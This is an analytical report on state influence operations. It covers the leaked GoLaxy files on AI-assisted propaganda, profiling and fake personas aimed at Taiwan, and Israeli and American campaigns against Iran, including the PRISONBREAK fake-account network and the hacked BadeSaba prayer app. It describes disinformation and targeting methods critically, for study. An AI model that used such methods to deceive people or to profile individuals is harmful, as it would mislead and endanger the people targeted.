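GoLaxy, a data company in Beijing, has claimed in leaked internal documents that it can already do much of what US Special Operations Command wants from AI agents. The documents describe software that follows political debate, picks out the people worth influencing, writes material for them and posts it from fake accounts. Much of the system concerns Taiwan, the self-governing island of 23 million people that China claims as its territory.

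### The leak and the company

In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, a link to files in Chinese. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, Goldstein initially thought they were spam, then pasted passages into a language model to find out what they were. He asked for help from Brett Benson, a Mandarin-speaking political scientist at Vanderbilt, who was "very skeptical" at first. They revealed the 399 pages through *The New York Times* in August 2025, then made them available in an online archive, *The GoLaxy Documents*, so that anyone could check the claims.

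The leaker appears to have been an employee angry about pay and working conditions, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). Most of the documents are undated, and most of the dated ones come from 2020, 2022 and 2023. GoLaxy called the newspaper's information "misinformation". It denied building a bot network or psychological profiling tools, or doing any work related to Hong Kong or elections. It said it used mainly open-source data and was not affiliated with any government body. After reporters contacted the company, it removed references to its national security work from its website. The best outside support for the documents comes from former US officials, who told the newspaper that American spy agencies had information confirming GoLaxy's work for Chinese intelligence and security agencies.

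The claim that GoLaxy is independent is hard to accept. The company grew out of the Institute of Computing Technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body, and its chairman is also the institute's deputy director. Sugon, a state-controlled supercomputer maker, is an investor. GoLaxy is not especially large. The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) cites an August 2022 valuation of $44.2 million.

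Doublethink Lab, a research organisation in Taipei, has analysed the documents in detail. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* reports its findings, including a list of GoLaxy's clients. The list names the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the Chinese internet; the Taiwan Affairs Office; the science and technology commission of the Central Military Commission, China's highest military body; and Unit 61716 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Unit 61716, also known as the 311 Base, is in Fuzhou, across the strait from Taiwan, and oversees psychological operations against the island. Its presence on the list suggests that the military was interested in GoLaxy's work, but doesn't show whether the unit bought a full propaganda system, a daily digest of Taiwanese news or something else.

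### An industry that began at home

GoLaxy belongs to a large industry that monitors public opinion, mostly inside China. No single company dominates the market. In *Outsourcing Influence*, a study for the German Marshall Fund, Ohlberg (2026) traces the industry to the Communist Party's view of public anger as a threat to its rule. In 2009 GoLaxy was already advertising a monitoring system, using the previous year's contaminated milk powder scandal as an example of a crisis that customers might want to catch early. Demand rose sharply after 2016, when the central government made officials at every level responsible for responding promptly to "public opinion incidents". Courts, hospitals, universities and tax offices began to buy software to warn them when criticism was spreading.

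Many vendors also sell tools for intervening in online discussions. Their apps let managers assign tasks to commentators, hand out talking points and check who has posted what. The commentators include government employees and volunteers, and the Communist Youth League alone has a part-time network of 20 million.

These tools work best in China, where officials can also delete posts that the commentators fail to drown out. Officials usually cannot delete posts on foreign platforms, which GoLaxy calls "uncontrolled overseas environments", and American platforms look for fake accounts and remove them. Campaigns abroad also need people who write the local language well, and they are scarce. Language models could help with that shortage, which is one reason the industry has adopted them so eagerly.

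### Monitoring

GoLaxy calls its system GoPro, short for a Chinese name that translates as "Intelligent Propaganda System". In pitch materials apparently meant for the leaders of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the company divides the system's work into four stages.

In the first stage, which GoLaxy calls "intelligent perception of political conditions", software collects each day's political events, measures how much attention each story gets, and estimates the stance and tone of the main media outlets and accounts. *The New York Times* reports that the company took in 1.8 million articles a day from WeChat and tens of millions of items from Weibo, both Chinese platforms, along with four million posts from X. It collected only 10,000 posts from Facebook, which is a serious gap for a company that studies Taiwanese opinion, because Facebook is one of the most popular platforms in Taiwan.

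The documents include one finished product of this stage, a "Taiwan Online Public Opinion Weekly Report" for 25 November to 1 December 2023, about six weeks before Taiwan's presidential and legislative elections. GoLaxy's analysts tracked 634,448 items of online content, or about 90,000 a day. They compared the stories told by the three main parties: the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which Beijing regards as pro-independence; the Kuomintang (KMT), which favours closer ties with China; and the smaller Taiwan People's Party. They also recorded jumps in media coverage of three opposition politicians, including the KMT's presidential candidate, Hou You-yi, and his running mate, Jaw Shaw-kang.

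Such a report is convenient for an official who cannot read 90,000 items a day. But Hou had announced Jaw as his running mate on 24 November, the day before the week began, so anybody who followed Taiwanese news would have expected the jump. More ambitiously, the report also assessed how the DPP was using an old dispute over a trade agreement with China to shape opinion. That required judging what voters cared about, and counts of posts are poor evidence of that.

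In December 2023, according to *The New York Times*, GoLaxy suggested specific messages that it or others could push to exploit divisions in Taiwanese opinion. It is unclear whether anyone used them, or whether GoPro ever generated and distributed propaganda automatically in Taiwan.

### Identifying targets

The second stage, "intelligent target identification", narrows a population down to a list of people. GoLaxy's main example comes from Hong Kong in 2020, when Beijing imposed a national security law that made much political dissent a crime. The company claims to have filtered 180,000 Twitter accounts down to about 3,000 key actors and more than 100 opinion leaders.

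GoLaxy's numbers do not show how many of the 3,000 belonged on the list. Suppose that 1% of the accounts belonged to key actors, and that the filter found 80% of these but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. The list would then hold 3,222 accounts, close to GoLaxy's total, and fewer than half would belong to key actors. Mistakes among the hundred or so opinion leaders would be easier to remove, because an analyst could read all of their accounts in a few days.

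In *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act*, an essay reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune, Goldstein and Benson write that GoLaxy then used fake profiles to "correct" people who spread what it considered lies about the law. GoLaxy denies this. Even if it did, the law's passage is not evidence that the campaign persuaded anyone, because Beijing did not need Hong Kong's consent to pass it.

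#### The Taiwan knowledge graph

GoLaxy's records on Taiwan go well beyond social media. Doublethink Lab counted 170 detailed files on politicians, as well as entries for 75 political parties, 1,478 companies, more than 13,000 religious organisations and nearly 24,000 civic associations. There are also about 23 million household registration records from closed databases. If these are genuine, they cover almost everyone on the island and are hard to reconcile with the company's statement that it relies mainly on open sources.

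A "knowledge graph" connects some of this material by storing each fact as a link between two things, such as a politician and a home town. GoLaxy's graph links parties to their founders, leaders, ideology and contact details, and has a field for each party's "attitude toward China". An analyst can then run searches that combine several links, for example to find "pan-green" politicians (those in the DPP's camp) who lead campaigns against China in a particular place, or "pan-blue" politicians (those in the KMT's camp) who hold positions from which they could block decisions.

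The graph improves on the maps of reposts that analysts usually draw because it includes people who seldom post. A temple committee or a farmers' association may have great influence in a rural district but hardly appear online. The technique also needs little computing power. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) describes how Geedge Networks, another company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, returned to knowledge graphs in 2024 when it ran short of the chips that large AI models need.

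However, errors build up along the links. The question about pan-green politicians depends on at least three links: the politician's camp, the campaign he or she leads, and the place where it happens. If each link is correct 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are correct only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Who leads a campaign is often a matter of opinion, unlike party membership, which is easy to look up. A single "attitude toward China" for a whole party is cruder still, because factions within Taiwanese parties disagree about China.

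#### Hardliner, friendly, swing and objective

In another project, GoLaxy planned to collect at least 50,000 news articles about Taiwan and sort the people mentioned in them into four groups: hardliner, friendly, swing and objective. Each group was to contain at least 1,000 key people, whom GoLaxy could then connect to divisive campaigns. Presumably a campaign would attack the hardliners, promote the friendly group and focus on persuading the swing group.

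The quota is the weakest part of this plan. Whoever set it had decided, before anyone had read the articles, that Taiwan has at least 1,000 influential people in each group. Analysts who found only 600 convincing cases for the swing group would have had to move 400 people into it from elsewhere. American officials in Vietnam had a similar problem when they gave provinces targets for defectors.

The number of articles also overstates the evidence about each person. Fifty thousand articles spread evenly over 4,000 people would give each of them about 12, but the president and party leaders would take a large share, which might leave many others with one or two. Software would have to infer a person's attitude from a reporter's summary or a short quotation, and language models have misclassified an outlet's quotation of a claim as support for it. The "objective" group adds a further difficulty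 because it describes how people argue rather than which side they are on, so a careful scholar who is also a hardliner could be placed in it.

### Writing and posting

In the third stage, AI tools write text, rewrite drafts in different styles and put together long articles for particular audiences. The documents also outline a plan to simulate the preferences, thinking and language of target audiences and to create at least 100 virtual personas. The personas would converse in Mandarin, English and Hoklo (often called Taiwanese) across ten scripted scenarios, using text, photographs, audio and video.

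In the Salt Lake Tribune essay, Goldstein and Benson make much larger claims for the personas. They describe content fitted to an individual's values, emotional tendencies and vulnerabilities, delivered by personas that adapt during a conversation, but they concede that the documents contain no specific examples of such conversations. The plan for Taiwan is much more modest. One persona run by a language model could talk to many people and adjust to each, but GoLaxy's reported targets are for the number of personas and scenarios, and the company could meet them without changing anyone's mind.

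The Hong Kong work took place in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese language model now connected to GoLaxy's public platform, came out in January 2025, after the years given on most of the dated documents. GoLaxy may well have combined its profiles with a strong language model since then, but this is mostly an inference from its website and its ambitions. Doing so is also easier now than when the documents were written, because language models have become much better and cheaper.

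The fourth stage is distribution. GoLaxy describes hundreds of automated accounts that post, comment and repost on Twitter, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, all run from one dashboard. It admits that it struggles to create convincing accounts in large numbers without the platforms noticing. It tries to solve this by making each account behave more like an ordinary person's. Ohlberg points out that this makes the accounts harder to detect but takes more effort, which makes it harder to reach the scale that automation was supposed to provide. The documents also mention trouble with Facebook and a shortage of money.

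The documents describe a campaign during the Covid pandemic in which GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's handling of the virus. The company hoped to rebut Western criticism and build support for the "Zero Covid" lockdowns, but public opposition eventually forced the government to abandon the policy.

### Chinese doctrine and the exercise of December 2025

The PLA has long grouped this kind of work under the "three warfares". Public opinion warfare competes for support at home and abroad, psychological warfare wears down an opponent's will, and legal warfare builds a case that China's actions are lawful. Lee (2025) places disinformation under public opinion warfare.

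"Cognitive domain operations" is a newer term. *Competing in the Cognitive Domain* (2026), a paper from a US defence institute in Hawaii, describes them as attempts to defeat an individual's will to resist, in the expectation that many such defeats will add up to a strategic victory. This helps explain why a psychological operations unit might want files on individuals, since a general report on Taiwanese opinion is of limited use for weakening one person's resolve. GoLaxy uses similar language in its sales material, and in an internal analysis that Ohlberg quotes, it calls intelligent propaganda "a new model for future military operations".

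China combined messaging with military manoeuvres in its Justice Mission 2025 exercise, held on 29 and 30 December 2025. In *Taiwan's Response to "Justice Mission-2025"*, Ocon traces the exercise through statements from Taiwan's defence ministry and coast guard. In the first full day, the ministry counted 130 Chinese aircraft, 90 of which crossed the median line of the Taiwan Strait, once an informal boundary. On the second day, Chinese artillery in Fujian province fired 27 rockets into the sea. The exercise affected 857 flights and more than 100,000 travellers.

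Walberg's *Justice Mission–2025* examines the posters that the PLA and affiliated channels released during the exercise. One, titled "Seal Ports, Cut Lines", shows hammers coming down on the north and south of the island. Others show handcuffs around Taiwan, and a shield bearing the Great Wall that turns back American transport aircraft. After the exercise, the Taiwan Affairs Office repeated these themes in official language, calling the exercise "necessary and just" and insisting that it targeted separatists and foreign interference, not the people of Taiwan. The posters' message to ordinary Taiwanese was thus that pressure would stop if they rejected their leaders.

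Several of the messages contained claims about what Chinese forces were doing at the time or had a right to do, and Taiwanese officials answered them.

| Chinese action | Message that went with it | Taiwan's official account |
|---|---|---|
| Warships and coast guard vessels approached the island | State media claimed a blockade of four ports | Shipping continued as usual, and no Chinese vessel came within 12 nautical miles |
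| Drones and aircraft flew nearby | Chinese outlets published a detailed photograph of Taipei, supposedly from a military drone | All drones stayed at least 24 nautical miles away |
| Coast guard ships patrolled near the outlying island of Kinmen | The Taiwan Affairs Office said that no "restricted waters" existed there and that the patrols were lawful | The coast guard called these waters restricted and paired a ship with each Chinese vessel |

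The first two messages are psychological warfare and the third is legal warfare. Taiwan's ministries are a party to the dispute, so their word alone is not enough. But outsiders can check whether ships entered a port, and the blockade claim was plainly false. A drone's distance is harder for the public to verify, which may be why the photograph caused more argument online.

Taiwan's National Security Bureau, its main intelligence agency, counted more than 19,000 "controversial" messages between 29 December and 2 January. Focus Taiwan's *CCP paired Taiwan drills with cyberattacks, cognitive warfare* (2026) reports that government networks also faced about two million attempted intrusions a day during China's drills. The messages encouraged doubt about the United States, Taiwan's armed forces and President Lai Ching-te. The bureau connected them to 799 abnormal accounts, though Taiwan News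 describes these as 799 clusters of accounts, which could mean many more accounts.

A total of 19,000 messages in five days is not very many. It averages 3,800 a day, about 4% of the daily volume that GoLaxy was tracking before the 2024 election, though the comparison is only rough because the two counts cover different periods and kinds of content. The bureau's category may also include messages that did not come from Beijing, since many Taiwanese people sincerely doubt that the United States would fight for them.

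There is also no measure of how the exercise affected opinion. On its second day, opposition lawmakers blocked a special defence budget of $39.8 billion for the fifth time, so the vote is weak evidence that intimidation worked. The KMT's chairwoman, Cheng Li-wun, blamed Lai's policies for the military pressure, while the Taiwan People's Party condemned the exercise.

China does not always want publicity for its manoeuvres. In early November 2026 it held an even larger naval exercise across the western Pacific without announcing or naming it. Lee and Blanchard (2026), in *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say*, quote a Taiwanese security official who compared it to a robber pointing a gun at a bank teller from inside a coat pocket. The official thought the governments concerned would notice the ships but the wider world would not, so China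 could apply pressure without a diplomatic backlash shortly before hosting a summit. If the official is right, China is choosing its audience when it decides whether to publicise an exercise with posters or keep it quiet.

There is no public evidence that GoLaxy's data guided either exercise.

### How far the claims hold up

GoLaxy wrote much of this material to win money and approval, and companies in that position exaggerate. It claimed, for example, that GoPro had "already produced certain political effects in relevant state departments", which is too vague to check. James Mulvenon, who studies Chinese information operations, told *The New York Times* that GoLaxy was "an incredibly important company" with deep ties to the security services, but questioned whether it could do what it promised. He added that there were few good examples of success in this field.

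Doublethink Lab has found only four live accounts that it confidently attributes to GoLaxy, partly because company engineers named in the documents had followed or befriended two of them. According to Ohlberg, the accounts found so far are at an early stage and do not appear to be running sophisticated campaigns. But researchers are most likely to find carelessly run accounts, such as those linked to the company's own engineers, so better-run accounts could exist undetected.

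Ohlberg also finds that most systems in the industry still depend on people. One "smart" commenting product, for example, mainly monitors the staff who write comments, simplifies their tasks and evaluates their performance. GoLaxy is experimenting with systems that write and post automatically, but Ohlberg concludes that fully autonomous systems were still largely in testing in April 2026.

Other evidence from Taiwan supports this. Jao (2026), in *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI*, describes a line from an AI prompt left in a post on a Chinese content farm, a site that produces articles in bulk. The line was an instruction to produce a version for Taiwanese readers, in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and no longer than 500 words. Somebody deleted it within two minutes, but it remained in the post's editing history. Like Storm-1516's checklist, the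 instruction defines its audience only very broadly. Jao also discusses a Chinese network that targeted Taiwan and that Meta removed. The network seems to have relied on people for coordination. Other operators clearly do use language models, and OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts that the company banned.

In a report that Taipei Times (2026) summarised in January, Taiwan's intelligence agency, the National Security Bureau, said that Chinese agencies employ technology companies to collect data on Taiwanese politicians, including their personal connections and positions on China. This closely matches the leaked GoLaxy files, but the report is weaker as independent confirmation because it came out five months after the leak and may draw on it.

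The bureau also recorded 45,590 fake accounts in 2025, up 62% from 28,216 in 2024, while pieces of disinformation rose by only 7%, to 2.3 million. The average fell from about 77 pieces per account to about 51. This may be because fake accounts now post less and look more human, or because the bureau has become better at finding them.

Elections are no clearer a test of whether such campaigns work. In January 2024 the DPP kept the presidency but came out weaker, and experts interviewed by *The New York Times* disagreed about whether China's efforts had contributed. Before the local elections of November 2026, Taiwanese officials reported nearly 2,700 suspicious Threads accounts to Meta, which owns the platform, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026). Doublethink Lab found that suspected Chinese accounts on Threads mostly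 criticised the DPP. Posts from 100 of them drew more than 25 million views, according to CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026). The DPP still made large gains, though Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*, notes that it failed to unseat KMT incumbents in key cities. The accounts evidently reached people, but they may have reduced the DPP's gains, had no effect, or annoyed enough voters to help the party.

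### Using profiles without persuasion

GoLaxy's profiles could be harmful even if the propaganda is weak. Cook suggests in *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, The Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* that China might use the company's files on American lawmakers for future espionage as well as influence. To recruit a spy, an intelligence officer may need only one official with debts or a grudge, and can examine each candidate by hand. A list on which more than half the names are wrong would waste most of a mass campaign's messages, but it could still save that officer months of searching.

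Coercion does not depend on persuasion either, because a threat can silence people who still believe they are right. Lin (2026), in *How China chases its critics inside Taiwan*, reports on threats against Taiwanese civilians, from comedians to the president's son. *Enemy Threats and R.O.C. Armed Forces Preparedness* (2025), from Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense, describes Chinese "bounty announcements" as a way to put psychological pressure on military personnel. Personal data make such pressure more frightening, because a soldier who learns that China knows his name, home and relatives has reason to worry even if he believes none of its propaganda.

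For these purposes, the household records are probably more useful than the profiles of politicians. A file listing a minister's party, education, birthplace and career mostly repeats what the minister has published, while a register of 23 million people could connect an unknown radar technician to an address and a family. In a war or an occupation, it could also help troops find people they wanted to arrest.

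This remains a concern about how the data could be used. None of the published analyses shows that anyone used GoLaxy's files to recruit or threaten a particular person, and China's intelligence services may already have better sources. The size of the American collection is also uncertain. *The New York Times* reports profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress, while The Online Citizen refers to data on all members of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023 and had more than 500 members. Both may be correct, but the shared number suggests that somebody may have confused the number of profiles with the number of the Congress.

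If Chinese agencies acted on the profiles, mistakes would hurt the people profiled more than the agencies. Benson and Goldstein make this point about Geedge's attempts to predict dissent inside China, where the technology's real accuracy is unknown and a poor prediction can still send the police to a harmless person's home. Beijing does not control Taiwan's police, but many Taiwanese work, trade or have family in China. Someone whom GoLaxy had labelled a hardliner because of one misread article might learn of the label only when crossing the Chinese border.

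## The wars with Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025 and fought it for twelve days, and American aircraft joined the attack on 22 June. On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked again, killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and openly called on Iranians to overthrow their government. In both wars Iranians received messages timed to the air strikes, urging them to free prisoners, desert or protest. Investigators have established some of the times in Iran to the minute, whereas Colonel Collins's account of texts and artillery in Ukraine gave no date or place.

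### Evin Prison, 23 June 2025

The day before the ceasefire, Israeli aircraft bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, which holds many of Iran's political prisoners. The strike came in the middle of the day, and Iranian authorities said that 80 people died. It was partly a message, since the Israeli military called the prison a "symbol of oppression for the Iranian people".

Fake accounts on X were posting about the strikes before they ended. Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025), in *We Say You Want a Revolution*, a report from the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, named the network PRISONBREAK and compared the times of its posts with those of the strikes. Human Rights Watch had worked out when the strikes happened from satellite images, heat readings, informed sources and early videos.

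| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:17 | The strikes begin |
| 11:52 | A PRISONBREAK account mentions an explosion at the prison, the network's first known post about it |
| 12:05 | The network's oldest account posts an AI-made video of a strike on the prison entrance |
| 12:06 | The first apparently genuine video of the aftermath appears on X |
| 12:09 | A PRISONBREAK account claims to have heard the explosions, and an account with links to the network posts an AI-made video of the prison burning |
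| 12:18 | The strikes end |
| 12:36 | The network begins urging residents to go to the prison and free the inmates |

Several international news outlets published the 12:05 video as real before BBC Persian identified it as a fabrication. The later posts assured people that the area was safe, but only the Israeli air force could have known whether more bombs were coming. If the operators had no contact with it, they were risking civilians' lives on a guess. Even if they did, they were endangering civilians by sending them to a damaged building full of guards, whether or not such calls are lawful.

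Hardly anyone responded to the calls to go to Evin, and all but one of them got very few views. The exception was a professionally edited video that combined AI imagery with apparently real footage of officials abusing detainees. It received 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes, though X's count does not show how many of the viewers were in Tehran. No crowd freed the prisoners. Security forces took control of the area that afternoon and moved the inmates to other prisons. Some of the people with most reason to hate Evin, including the Nobel laureate Narges Mohammadi and other prominent Iranian human rights defenders, condemned the bombing and did not see it as a liberation.

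The fake video of the bombing would rate high on the Breakout Scale, in Category 5, because mainstream media repeated it uncritically and Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, reposted it. It would get this rating even though the action the network wanted never happened.

### How PRISONBREAK worked

Darren Linvill's team at Clemson University found the first 37 accounts, and the final list has 53. The operators created nearly all of them in 2023 but published 99.5% of the posts after the start of January 2025. About half the accounts had email addresses at the same obscure domain. At least three-quarters of the posts came from X's website rather than its phone app, and activity rose in the morning and fell in the early evening. This looks like the work of paid staff in an office.

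The posts followed the course of the war. On 13 June, as the bombing began, the network shared at least nine posts with pictures of supposed unrest, such as a burning military vehicle. Two days later it told Iranians to withdraw their money and posted videos of queues at cash machines, at least some apparently made with AI. A run on the banks would have hurt ordinary people whether or not it weakened the government.

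From 20 to 22 June the accounts urged people to shout "Death to Khamenei" from their balconies at eight each evening, as Iranians had done in earlier protests. The idea was sensible, since frightened people are more likely to protest if they think their neighbours are protesting too, but anyone in Tehran could check whether they were by listening at eight. The network's videos of the shouting got 20,000 to 60,000 views each, far more than its usual posts. Several were other people's recordings, which the operators had cropped and passed off as their own, and in one the picture looped while the sound did not.

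Much of the network's reach was artificial. The operators posted in X groups for opponents of the Iranian government, who needed little persuading, and in a 17,600-member group whose users promise to follow one another. The operators also seem to have paid for engagement. Fittarelli and colleagues examined 83 accounts that had reposted one item from @TelAviv_Tehran, the account that posted the video of the burning prison, and judged that 70 of them sold engagement. All 70 had also shared PRISONBREAK posts.

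After the ceasefire the network turned to Iran's water and power shortages. In August it shared a video in which AI-generated versions of three singers perform a protest anthem with new words calling for revolution. The video had 466 views on YouTube when Fittarelli and colleagues wrote their report. All three singers live in Iran and have been to prison for supporting earlier protests. A court had sentenced one of them, Toomaj Salehi, to death, but the sentence was overturned. The operators, at very little risk to themselves, invented a call to revolution for which the singers could have been punished.

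### Who ran the network

Fittarelli and colleagues thought it most likely that an Israeli agency, or a contractor it closely supervised, ran the network. They rated the likelihood that an American agency ran it as medium-high, and the likelihood that any other government did as low.

Fittarelli and colleagues argue mainly from timing. The first video appeared while bombs were still falling and the edited one within an hour of the last strike, which suggests that somebody had prepared them in advance. The argument is good but not conclusive, because the first video came 48 minutes after the first strike and 13 minutes after the network's first post about it, and AI tools can animate a photograph of a gate in less time than that. Fittarelli and colleagues concede that a professional group could conceivably have worked that fast without advance notice, but they find it less likely.

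The other evidence is mixed. The network promoted a pro-Israeli account, which points to Israel more than the United States. The posting hours match a working day in Israel, but they would also suit anyone pretending to live in Iran. Sa'ar's repost is weak evidence, since he may have been fooled along with the news outlets. All three explanations involve governments, but an exiled opposition group could have had the same aims and better Persian. Such a group would have needed a tip-off or had to work very quickly, so Israel or a contractor remains the best explanation. The researchers say they cannot confirm it without account data that X does not share.

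Israel has denied the allegation only through an unnamed senior defence official, who works in the military's operations directorate. NPR's *Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war* (2026) reports the denial, but also reports the official as saying that Israel had sent videos of the Evin bombing to Iranian officials to intimidate them. The official may not have been speaking for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, which is a separate organisation with its own influence branch, or may not have known what it was doing.

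### How the Mossad studied Iranians

The founder of that branch, identified only as O., described its work to an Israeli newspaper in May 2026. According to *Secret Mossad branch revealed* (Ilnai, 2026), O. set up the branch in 2021 after consulting advertisers, journalists and political campaigners. He then created a department to follow public moods and media trends in Iran. The department monitored social networks and the press, which some colleagues did not consider intelligence, and used opinion polls conducted inside the country. O. estimated that starting work on a new country would take at least a year, partly because staff would need to study the audience.

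Before the 2026 war the branch built what one source called a "poison machine" of fictitious social media accounts. It also cultivated real online influencers and created others with AI. This makes the attribution of PRISONBREAK to Israel more plausible but does not confirm it. The Mossad is known to have used AI in this work to produce content. Software may well have sorted the posts that its analysts read, but that is an inference from how such work is usually done. Reports of Israeli "data fusion" in the same war concern finding people to bomb, not working out what would persuade them. The Israeli official told NPR that hacked traffic cameras had helped to locate Khamenei, and the Israeli journalist Omer Benjakob thought it very likely that Israel had used what a layman would call AI to combine such data.

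The branch's clearest success had a tiny audience. In November 2022, during protests over the death of Mahsa Amini after her arrest by the morality police, it leaked an old photograph of the senior official Rostam Ghasemi embracing a woman who wore no headscarf. He left the government within days. O. says that such exposures have removed quite a few officials and are much cheaper than assassination. Few campaigns have evidence of a real change in behaviour, such as a resignation. But Ghasemi may have left for another reason, since the government cited his health and he reportedly died of cancer a few months later.

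O. concluded that fear kept the wider public off the streets, because the government had convinced people that it knew everything. To reduce that fear, his branch released photographs on 13 June 2025 of Mossad agents operating inside Iran. Iranian security agencies responded by arresting hundreds of supposed Israeli spies. The Mossad says that none of them worked for it, which would mean that the release led to the arrest of innocent people.

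The Mossad could see from the polls that opposition was growing, but not who would act on it. The mass protests that broke out in December 2025 began among merchants in Tehran's bazaar, whom the branch regarded as part of the government's base. It had been targeting young people and supporters of Reza Pahlavi, the son of the last shah. A source told Ilnai of the protests, "We had no connection to it." The government crushed them in January, killing tens of thousands of people, according to *For Iranians to Rise Up, a Clear Path for Regime Defectors* (Dagres, 2026).

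### The opening of the 2026 war

Israel used old-fashioned deception before the attack. NPR reports that the night before, generals kept their cars out of their usual spaces at military headquarters in Tel Aviv in case Iranian spotters were watching. In the preceding days, American warplanes were parked in southern Israel to draw attention away from Ramat David, the northern base where Israeli jets would take off. As in Operation Fortitude, the audience was a few enemy officers and analysts.

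The Israeli official is the only source for these measures, and nobody has produced evidence from the Iranian side that they worked. Khamenei's death at the start of the war suggests that Iran's leaders did not expect an attack that morning. But they could have misjudged the timing even if they never noticed these measures, and American cyber operations were also disrupting Iran's communications and sensors.

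At 9:52 a.m., shortly after the first explosions, Iranians began to receive alerts from BadeSaba, an app that tells Muslims when to pray. The first read "Help has arrived". Over the next half hour, more alerts called for a "People's Army" and told soldiers to lay down their weapons. Olejnik's *Information warfare in Iran* reports that they also promised the soldiers amnesty. Hackers also replaced the content of several Iranian news sites. In a video address after the strikes began, President Donald Trump likewise told the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects Iran's political system, to "lay down your weapons", according to Asadzade's *Why the Islamic Republic Still Stands* (2026). The similarity suggests that whoever wrote the alerts knew the official line, though it is not unusual to offer amnesty to soldiers who surrender.

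Nobody claimed the hack at first. In *Hacked App Part of US/Israeli Propaganda Campaign Against Iran*, Schneier (2026) argued from the speed of the hack that a government was probably responsible, and could imagine either the United States or Israel doing it. LaPresse (2026) reported that the Wall Street Journal attributed the hack to Israel the same day, citing people close to the matter. The official who spoke to NPR later confirmed that Israel had hacked the app to urge soldiers to defect. The attribution is therefore much firmer than the one for PRISONBREAK, although it still relies on unnamed sources.

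#### How many people saw the alerts

Most reports say people have downloaded BadeSaba more than 5 million times. Olejnik gives 37 million installations without a source. Both could be accurate, because the lower figure covers only Google's app store, which displays downloads in broad bands, and Iranians also use other stores. Neither figure measures how many people saw the alerts, because downloads include those on phones that their owners have since replaced or switched off, and some users block notifications.

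Internet outages also affected whether the alerts could reach people. Doug Madory of the monitoring company Kentik saw connections in Iran fall sharply at 10:36 Tehran time and again at 15:17, after which little remained, according to a Reuters report carried by CTV News. The first alerts ended about a quarter of an hour before the first drop. The next day's alerts told rank-and-file members of the Revolutionary Guards how to surrender and protesters where to gather, according to Fortune (2026), which cites the security company Flashpoint, but few people can have received these instructions unless the app could still reach phones through Iran's domestic network.

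The choice of app was a simple form of segmentation. Hamid Kashfi, a security researcher, told Reuters that it was a smart move because BadeSaba's users tend to be religious and to include government supporters. Such people seldom hear foreign broadcasts, but they may also be the least inclined to trust a message from Israel. The alerts did not target soldiers specifically. If one user in fifty served in the armed forces or police, 98% of the alerts went to people who could not desert. Because the alerts went to millions of people, receiving one did not suggest that a soldier was disloyal, as carrying a leaflet can.

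### Defections and protests

The strongest claims that the campaign was working came from people who wanted it to look successful. On 31 March the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, spoke of "widespread desertions", and Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, also said Iranians were defecting. Goldstone, a scholar quoted by The Times of Israel (2026), saw no sign of defections among the guards, the army or the Basij, the militia that polices protests.

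Dagres, an Iran specialist at the Washington Institute, counted only five reported high-level defections by May. Two were diplomats who left in January, before the war, after the killing of protesters. She also found reports of officers abandoning barracks and of men leaving missile and Basij units, but could not verify the numbers because the internet was down. The reported reasons were late pay, neglect by commanders and the wish to be with their families. Viet Cong defectors gave RAND similar reasons. No published evidence connects any desertion to the BadeSaba alerts.

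The offer was weak. Unlike a Viet Cong guerrilla, an Iranian soldier had no allied troops to surrender to. Dagres points out that Washington promised immunity without explaining how to claim it, and that neither country publicly offered defectors money or a safe place to live. Pahlavi said in January that more than 100,000 people from the security forces and ministries had registered with him as potential defectors, but as far as Dagres knew, no government had offered to vet them. The figure probably overstates how many were ready to act, because signing up online required no commitment. Apparently nobody used the list, even though the people on it had at least answered a message.

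The public received contradictory instructions. Trump told Iranians to take over their government after the military campaign ended, but the app listed gathering places on the second day of bombing. In March Netanyahu called people onto the streets for Nowruz, the Persian New Year, while Israeli aircraft targeted Basij checkpoints. This was the most direct attempt in either war to back an appeal to the public with military force. The Israeli news site Ynet wrote that "the Iranians remained at home".

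Fear is the most likely reason. Ynet's *Ambitious Mossad plan to spark Iran uprising seems to fall short* cites officials who said that Iran's security forces had so far deterred mass protest. The government also addressed the public through shows of force. Its supporters rallied late into the night, often with guns, and trucks with machine guns stood at checkpoints. In NATO's behaviour model, most opponents of the government already had the motivation to protest but lacked a safe opportunity, which more messages criticising the government could not give them.

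The Mossad argues that nobody tried its real plan. Ynet reports about 15,000 Kurdish fighters were supposed to invade from the west with Israeli air support and keep the security forces busy while crowds came out. Trump stopped this about a week into the war, after Turkey reportedly objected. The failure at Nowruz therefore does not show what the appeals would have achieved alongside an invasion. However, one Israeli minister said the Mossad had failed to deliver much of what it promised even before then. Israeli military intelligence says it warned in writing that the regime was unlikely to collapse and would immediately cut off the internet, which is what happened. Ministers say they never heard such objections.

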